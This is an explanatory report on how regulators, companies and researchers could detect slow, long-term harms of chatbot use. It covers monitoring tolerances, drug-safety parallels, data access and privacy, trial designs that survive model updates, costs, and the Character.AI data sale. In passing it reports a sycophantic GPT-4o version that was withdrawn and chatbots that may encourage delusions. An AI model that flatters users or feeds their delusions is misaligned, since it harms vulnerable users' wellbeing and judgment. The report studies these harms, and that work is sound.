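Their solution comes from banking, where firms expect some fraud and raise an alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, a regulator might require a report if the share of weekly users with signs of psychosis or mania rose from 0.07 to 0.08 per cent and stayed there for three months. Among 800 million weekly users, that increase would be 80,000 people.

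A tolerance would catch a harm that was still growing, even without a single identifiable incident, but it would miss one that had levelled off before the regulator set the baseline. A company could also exceed the tolerance, or stay within it, by changing its classifier. Gomez and colleagues therefore want companies to agree on categories first, because OpenAI's "risk factors" and Anthropic's "disempowerment potential" overlap but don't measure the same thing.

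### What the US standards agency found missing

The United States has no general federal duty to monitor chatbots, but its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has examined how organisations monitor them. Rao, Keller and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops with more than 250 participants in total for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026). They sorted monitoring into six categories. Two of these concern people: human factors (how people and the system interact) and large-scale impacts.

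Human factors had the longest list of problems. Participants said practitioners know too little about who uses AI systems, how people's behaviour changes as they use them, and how people and systems influence each other over time. Asking users is hard because most people ignore pop-up surveys and those who answer tend to be unhappy. One participant said an organisation can take months to approve even a study that is exempt from ethical review. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues take as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the topic.

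On large-scale impacts, they cite a question from earlier work about how an incident database could record a harm spread over thousands of people and perhaps invisible in any one of them. They leave open both this question and how to monitor over the long term instead of waiting for incidents. They list the burden of long-term tracking as a barrier when discussing whether the system still works as intended, but not when discussing its effects on people.

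The paper is a catalogue of expert opinion and is not binding. It excludes broad economic and social trends, so it would not cover the dispute over entry-level jobs. The workshops took place in April and May 2025, before most of the large studies of chatbot users appeared.

### What drug regulators can do

Drug regulators faced the same problem earlier, since trials before approval are usually too short and too small to reveal rare or late side effects. In 2007, partly in response to Vioxx, the US Congress authorised the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to order companies to run safety studies after approval. The FDA also built Sentinel, a system for analysing the insurance claims and health records of well over 100 million people. These records show who received a drug, when, and what illnesses they were later treated for.

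The blood thinner dabigatran shows why both a record of exposure and adjustment for confounding matter. After its approval in 2010, the FDA received a large number of reports of serious bleeding, but doctors may have been more likely to report bleeding with a new drug than with warfarin, the old one. When the FDA used a pilot version of Sentinel to compare bleeding rates among new users of each drug, stomach and bowel bleeding was less than half as common with dabigatran. That analysis did not adjust for differences between the patients. A later FDA study of more than 134,000 older people made that adjustment and found more major stomach and bowel bleeding with dabigatran than with warfarin, though fewer strokes and deaths.

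AI regulators have reports of harm but not the other data that drug regulators use. Like the FDA's early bleeding reports, the 185 accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed came without a count of users to compare them with. Companies know how often each user account accesses each model, but no system links this to health, school or employment records. Many people also use several chatbots, just as they buy non-prescription painkillers from several shops, so one company's records may show only part of their use.

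The AI Office also cannot order a study of users the way the FDA can order a study of patients. Under the amended AI Act, it can inspect a company, appoint outside experts and require the company to keep data, and these powers cover consumer chatbots whose developer also made the model. But it can use them only to check compliance with the Act, which places few duties on companies regarding long-term effects on users.

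Copying Sentinel would not be enough to detect slow-onset harm. Americans often change insurers, so few records cover one person for a decade. Insurance claims also include only problems that led to treatment. Such a system could detect a rise in hospital admissions for psychosis, but not a rise in loneliness or a loss of skill.

### Who can see long-term usage data?

AI companies hold nearly all the long-term records of how people use chatbots, and outsiders have three main ways to see some of them.

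One option is data donation, in which users download their own history and give it to researchers. The researchers can then survey the same people, which makes donation well suited to studying effects on users. But donors may not be representative of users in general. In the deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues, only 326 of 625 participants shared usage data, even though they were already taking part in a paid study.

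Another is the EU's Digital Services Act, under which approved researchers can request data from very large online platforms and search engines. Those companies must assess risks to users' physical and mental well-being every year, whether or not an incident has occurred. Of these rules, the Act comes closest to passing the test. But it covers a chatbot only if the chatbot is part of a service that the Commission has designated as very large. Even then, researchers would receive data about use and have to measure loneliness or skill themselves.

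The third is direct access by invitation. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research have tested AI companies' models this way, and in late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company.

These organisations mainly study models, not people, so their presence does not mean that anyone independent is following users. But if OpenAI agreed, an evaluator inside the company could check, for example, whether a fall in the published share of users in crisis came from a change in the classifier.

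### The privacy objection

Long-term tracking requires keeping a record of what people confide to a chatbot, perhaps for years, which could be stolen or demanded by a court. In 2025 an American judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones users had deleted, as evidence in a copyright case. Some people, including some who have nobody else to confide in, may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they know the company keeps their conversations.

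Removing names is not enough to keep users anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of activity could identify a user, and a longer record contains more of both.

In the FDA's Sentinel system, insurers and hospital systems keep their own records. The FDA sends each of them a question, and they run the analysis on their own computers and return only totals. AI companies could answer researchers' questions in the same way, though an auditor would have to check that they ran the analysis correctly.

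Totals can still reveal something about individuals, especially in small groups. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise to each published number. A setting called ε (epsilon) controls how strong the protection is. Adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most *e*^ε. When ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.1, and the standard method for a single count of users adds noise with a typical size of √2/ε, or about 14 people.

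This protection requires more noise when a company tracks people over time. If the company publishes a count every week for a year, one person may appear in all 52. To give that person the same protection over the whole year, the simplest method needs 52 times as much noise, or about 735 people per count. That much noise barely affects a total of 560,000 users, but it would hide most changes in a group of 1,000. More efficient methods need less noise, but small groups remain the hardest to study, and they may include the long-term users most likely to show slow-onset harm.

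A company could instead score each conversation for signs of dependence, keep the dated scores and delete the text. This would protect users' privacy much better, but nobody could later apply an improved classifier to the old conversations. As a compromise, the company could keep full conversations only from users who volunteer for a fixed period, and keep just the scores from everyone else. Researchers could then compare the two groups' scores to see how unusual the volunteers were.

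## How can a study outlast the models it tests, and when is it worth the cost?

Years of records are worth keeping only if the findings still apply when the study ends, and in a two-year study of a chatbot they may not. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) reports that developers replace families of language models every six to nine months. At that rate, the company may change the chatbot's model three or four times before the last survey. Participants will have used several models in turn, and the results won't describe any one of them. By the time a journal publishes the study, nobody may be using the model it began with. The company can then dismiss bad findings by saying it has since fixed the problem, or apply good ones to a product the researchers never tested.

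In medicine, the delay between a model's release and the publication of a trial testing it is already long. Bin Tareaf and colleagues examined 11,628 papers on language models in healthcare and found that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months before the trial was published. For preprints, which researchers post before peer review, the median was three months. Sixty-two per cent of the trials tested a family of models that its developer had stopped updating.

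Bin Tareaf and colleagues blame the choice of model more than the length of trials, because trials of families still receiving updates were no further behind than other studies. That inference is doubtful. A slow trial also gives the developer more time to discontinue the model before publication, so a trial could start with the newest model and still end up in the discontinued group. The comparison was also small, since only 22 trials named a family still in development.

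### Which findings survive a new model

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 publications, separates measurements of the past from claims about the present. A finding about how GPT-4 affected pupils in 2023 stays true of those pupils, but it becomes misleading when worded as a finding about AI today. Such wording is common. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of papers that evaluate language models, estimates that just over half of the abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested.

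Some claims about models beyond those tested are justified, because the effect comes from how people use them. If an assistant writes all of someone's code, that person stops practising, whichever company made the assistant. In the ALEKS maths records, study time kept falling across 11 quarters, while developers repeatedly replaced their models.

Flattery depends more on the model. OpenAI withdrew its most sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days, and researchers who spent two years studying that version would have learned little about its successors. The Turkish maths trial falls in between. The same GPT-4 lowered exam scores when it gave answers but not when it gave hints, so the harm came from the product's design and could recur with any later model that gives answers the same way.

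Before paying for a long study, researchers should write down how they think the harm occurs and ask whether it would still occur with a different model.

A study of a retired model can also matter because the model's effects on people can outlast it. On Hoosfield, Lawes and Gilbert spread manure on one barley plot for 20 years, then stopped on half of it. Poulton and colleagues report that 150 years later, that half still yields almost 2 tonnes a hectare more than land that never had fertiliser or manure. A deactivation experiment could test for similarly lasting effects in AI users.

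### When Rothamsted changes an experiment

Rothamsted's scientists have kept trials going for more than 180 years while farming changed. Poulton and colleagues distinguish essential changes, which stop an experiment from failing, from planned changes, which keep it relevant to current farming or answer a new question. Adding chalk before acidity kills the wheat is an essential change. Scientists from several disciplines discuss each change at length, and they generally intend it to last for many years. They avoid changing a trial to answer a question that a short, separate experiment could answer better.

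Crop varieties, the closest parallel to AI models, change more often. The staff may replace them every four or five years, and they choose wheats they expect to stay on the national recommended lists for at least five years. Rothamsted Research (2024) quotes Poulton as saying that Broadbalk is "still recognizably the same" experiment.

However, a new crop variety can change the result of a field trial. For about 30 years after a redesign in the 1960s, barley on Hoosfield often yielded as much with mineral fertiliser as with manure. Since the mid-1990s the manured plots have sometimes yielded more, and Poulton and colleagues think newer varieties can make better use of the improved soil. Similarly, a habit that was harmless with one AI model might be harmful with the next.

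When the staff changed how they measured hay on Park Grass, they tried a new harvesting machine alongside the usual one in 1959 and compared the methods again in 1992–94. These comparisons gave them a factor for converting between yields from before and after 1960. They have also limited the depth of ploughing so that new soil samples remain comparable with those from 150 years ago. Researchers who follow AI users should likewise keep the same questionnaires and unassisted tests when the models change.

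### Designs that allow for new models

Suppose a company wants to know whether a chatbot's long-term memory makes users lonelier, and expects to release three new models over the next two years.

The company could run a **standing holdout** by withholding memory from a random 1 per cent of its users for two years, while moving everyone to each new model on the same day. Comparing the two groups would estimate the effect of memory across the models people used, but not its effect with any one model. Online platforms have run long holdouts, including one in which Facebook withheld some of its content filters for two years. This is evidence that a company can run one, but not that it would work as well for a chatbot.

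People in the holdout may get the missing feature elsewhere. If 40 per cent of them use a rival chatbot whose memory has the same effect, the measured difference shrinks to 60 per cent of the true one. The company would then need nearly three times as many people to detect it.

Withholding AI altogether is harder still. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) warns that people in a control group can use commercial AI tools after hours, and may encounter AI in ordinary search engines. In the deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues, 81 per cent of those who finished the study in the two-week group fully complied, even with software blocking AI sites. If 19 per cent of those still complying lapsed every two weeks, under 1 per cent would get through a year. The same people would probably lapse repeatedly, so the true figure would be higher, but full compliance for a year would still be hard to achieve.

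People in a holdout group can also fall behind at work. If they lose contracts to people who have AI, money worries may make them lonelier and so mask any loneliness that AI causes in the other group. Withholding only the AI's memory avoids most of this problem.

Researchers could recruit a new group whenever the company releases a major model, and turn memory on for a random half of each group. They could then compare the effects of memory after six months with model A and after six months with model B. Similar effects would suggest that memory causes the harm, and different effects would suggest that the models do.

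Testing whether memory's effect differs between models takes many people. If the effect is half as large with one model as with the other, detecting that difference takes about eight times as many people in each group as detecting the larger effect alone. Later recruits may also differ from earlier ones, especially if researchers want people who have never used AI.

This design is a proposal. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest a similar one for medical trials, which could treat the model as a replaceable component. Zhao and colleagues enrolled people in two waves about a month apart, but they pooled the results and did not compare models. *AI-Integrated Learning Management System for Middle School* (2026) has no results yet, but it sets out a plan to follow pupils into high school, possibly with a staggered rollout. The study would restrict AI access by class list and log requests for help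 to detect pupils who get access they shouldn't have.

Researchers could keep a random group on the original model, frozen as a reference, while everyone else gets the updates. If both groups change in the same way, the updates are probably not the cause. Kirk and colleagues used fixed models in their trial of warm and cold chatbots, but only for four weeks. Moore and colleagues reran GPT-4o alongside newer models, but they compared the models' replies, not their effects on users.

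The company that provides the reference model may retire it before the study ends. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) lists retirement dates for commercial models and counts papers published after the model they used had been retired. Open-weight models carry less of this risk because anyone can download and keep them. But participants may tire of an outdated model and switch to another, and researchers should not leave people with a model that has a known dangerous fault.

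A cheaper option is to run the old and new models side by side for two months at each release, as Rothamsted did with its harvesting machines, and add up the differences. But if each comparison has a margin of error of ±0.05 SD, the margin for the total grows to about ±0.10 SD after four releases. A two-month comparison would also miss any difference that takes longer to appear.

Whatever the study's design, researchers should record which model each person used on each date, along with its standing instructions and memory settings. This log lets them check whether a change in users followed a change in the model, although it can't estimate an effect by itself. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that only half of the medical trials that named a model gave enough detail to identify the version. A company's own log may also leave out changes to the instructions.

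*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends "pinning" a model, which means using the same version for the whole study. This works well for a four-week trial. Over two years, pinning would keep the comparison clean, but the tested product would become less and less like the one other people use, so scheduled updates with a small reference group are usually better.

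### What a year-long study might cost

In the earlier example of an effect that grows by 0.01 SD a month, a year-long trial had to enrol 2,020 people per group, or 4,040 in all. Zhao and colleagues paid people $40 a week to give up AI. Paying all 4,040 participants at that rate for 52 weeks would cost about $8.4 million.

The deactivation experiment paid its control group for only one day. If the year-long study did the same, payments would total about $4.2 million, because only the half of participants giving up AI would be paid for the whole year. But unequal pay may have caused the uneven dropout in that experiment, so the calculation below uses $8.4 million, the cost of paying both groups equally.

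The real cost could be higher or lower. Payments would stop for people who dropped out, but staff, software and recruitment would cost extra. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 people to enrol 625, and at that rate, enrolling 4,040 would mean screening about 51,000. People who accept $40 a week for two weeks may want more per week for a year. *Principles and Guidelines* sets a stricter standard for new causal claims, a 0.5 per cent risk of a false alarm instead of 5 per cent. Meeting it would take about 6,850 people and $14 million in payments.

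### Which assumption decides whether it is worth it

A simple estimate of the study's value is

value = *p* × *h* × *N* − cost,

where *p* is the chance that the result changes a decision for the better, *h* is the harm this avoids per user, in dollars, and *N* is the number of users still exposed when the decision takes effect.

Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, so the figures here are assumptions. Suppose *p* is 5 per cent and *N* is 100 million. If the harm would put one user in 500 into treatment costing $1,000, *h* is $2. The expected benefit is then $10 million, slightly more than the cost. The table changes one assumption at a time.

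| Assumption | Low value | Expected benefit | High value | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of changing a decision, *p* | 1% | $2 million | 20% | $40 million |
| Harm avoided per user, *h* | $0.20 | $1 million | $20 | $100 million |
| Users still exposed, *N* | 100,000 | $10,000 | 500 million | $50 million |

Halving any of the three factors halves the benefit, but *N* has by far the widest range. If the harm comes from one model that is nearly out of use, 100,000 users might be left, and avoiding it would have to be worth $1,680 to each of them to cover the study's cost. If it comes from ordinary chatbot use, 500 million people might still be exposed, and 34 cents each would be enough. Whether the study is worth its cost therefore depends mainly on whether the finding carries over to later models. The objection that opened this section holds for a study of one model's quirks,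 but not for a study of a lasting kind of use.

The company can also raise *p* by announcing in advance what result would make it change the product. Without that commitment, *p* may be close to zero for a finding that would reduce revenue, in which case the study would be a waste of money however many people were at risk. For a product with 100 million users, $8.4 million is about 8 cents per user, but the company would pay all of it while users received most of the benefit, so it may decline to fund a study that is well worth doing.

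Researchers should also compare a long study with a cheaper one. Participant payments in the deactivation experiment came to at most about $40,000, roughly 200 times less than the cost of the long study. If a two-week study would lead to the same decision, the extra $8.4 million isn't worth spending. The long study is worth considering when the short one wouldn't settle the decision, for instance because the harm may take a year to appear.

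### Should developers delay a release?

Suppose a new voice companion would give each user $100 of benefit in its first year but has a one in ten chance of doing $300 of harm. If the company studies it after release and withdraws it after a year on finding harm, the expected harm is $30 per user, which leaves an expected net gain of $70. Releasing it during the study is therefore better than finishing the study first, which some people would prefer.

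But suppose the harm lasts ten years in all, continuing after the system is withdrawn, at $300 a year. The expected loss is then $300, and waiting is better, provided the study would have found the harm. Whether the harm can be reversed therefore matters more than its size in the first year. Release with monitoring may be justified if the risk is a temporary dip in mood, but the risk that a child fails to learn to read would justify much more caution.

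Delaying a release can reveal a slow harm only if at least a few thousand volunteers use the product during the wait. Everyone else would stay on the old model. If chatbot use in general causes the harm, they will suffer it anyway, and if the new model is safer, the delay itself will harm them. Delay makes most sense for a new feature, such as memory or a lifelike voice, that might lead people to use chatbots in a new way.

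The company could also release the feature to a random tenth of its adult users first. This forgoes some of the benefit, but it limits the harm and creates a comparison group. However, a year is a long time to hold back a feature, and rivals may release theirs to everyone in the meantime.

### Assigning people to use AI or to give it up

Random assignment is easiest to justify when researchers don't know which condition is better for the participants, which is still the case for ordinary chatbot use among adults. If researchers already have good reason to think a model encourages delusions, they should instead study people who have already used it, or test its replies without users.

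Giving up AI carries risks too, since someone may rely on a chatbot for support at night or need it to keep up at work. Payment makes these risks harder to judge, because a person short of money might stay off AI for $40 a week ($2,080 over a year) even when doing so harmed them. Researchers could instead pay for completed surveys whether or not people stayed off AI. More participants would go back to using it, but nobody would lose income by doing so.

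Excluding people with serious mental illness protects them during the trial, but it means researchers learn the least about the users who may be at greatest risk. Monitoring patients who already choose to use chatbots would provide weaker evidence, but it would not require assigning anyone to something dangerous.

A company can put users in a holdout without their knowledge. This may be acceptable when the feature withheld is a new voice, but not when it is a safeguard that recognises suicidal messages. The company should give that safeguard to everyone and accept a weaker comparison.

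Long studies also need a rule for stopping early. The Women's Health Initiative stopped a hormone therapy trial when the harms outweighed the benefits. Poulton and colleagues describe visiting trials where more than half the plots were bare because the soil was too acid. The usual excuse was that the treatments were original and could not be changed. They reply that once a trial has established the damage, more years of failed crops provide no useful information. The case for stopping is much stronger when the damage is to people.

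### Who keeps the record when a company fails?

A study that outlasts several models may also outlast the company that made them. Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on the platform, according to a court filing described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). Records of their chats would be among the most useful for studying dependence, but also among the most sensitive.

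Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale of Character.AI users' chats. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors. The records included conversations about self-harm and eating disorders, and risk scores the company had given to some users. The states said that nothing in the deal limited what the buyer could do with the data.

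The buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, first offered $10 million. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the November contract required a court order letting the chats move without further consent from users. Character.AI's privacy promises in that contract would lapse when the sale closed. *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the court ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data.

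The company announced on 2 December that the same buyer had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. It says chat histories will move with the platform so that people can keep using their accounts, and that no data from users under 18 will transfer. The sale still needs court approval, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

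Leaving out minors' data protects them, but it could make an important study impossible. Giella notes in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in 2025. Because teenagers did not choose that change, studying it might have shown what happens when heavy users lose a companion. Researchers would need the old usage records and a way to contact the same people. But the users' original agreement with the company is not consent to such a study, however valuable the study might be, and most teenagers probably never imagined that a researcher might read their chats.

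A research body can sometimes take over a failed company's records. In June 2025 the nonprofit TTAM Research Institute and the co-founder of the genetic testing company 23andMe won an auction for the DNA data of 23andMe's customers with a bid of $305 million, and agreed to new limits on how the data could be used, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Co-Founder, Former CEO Wins Auction for Genetic Data* (2025). Few research bodies could raise that much, and it is better to begin negotiating privacy terms before the records go to auction.

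Rothamsted's founder, Lawes, set up a trust in 1889 that still owns the estate and provides an annual research grant, so the trials and the stored soil did not depend on his heirs or on a business. A long study of AI users could have a similar custodian, such as a university or charity, with money set aside from the start. The custodian would hold the survey answers, unassisted test results and dated model versions, and store participants' contact details separately. If the AI company failed, researchers could still follow the participants, but they would lose access to new usage data.

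This custodian would hold data about people, so it would need stricter rules than Rothamsted's soil archive to protect their privacy. Participants should agree at the start to what it keeps and for how long, and be able to withdraw their data later. The agreement should also ban any sale of the records, name who would take them over if the custodian closed, and set a date for deleting them if no suitable successor could be found.
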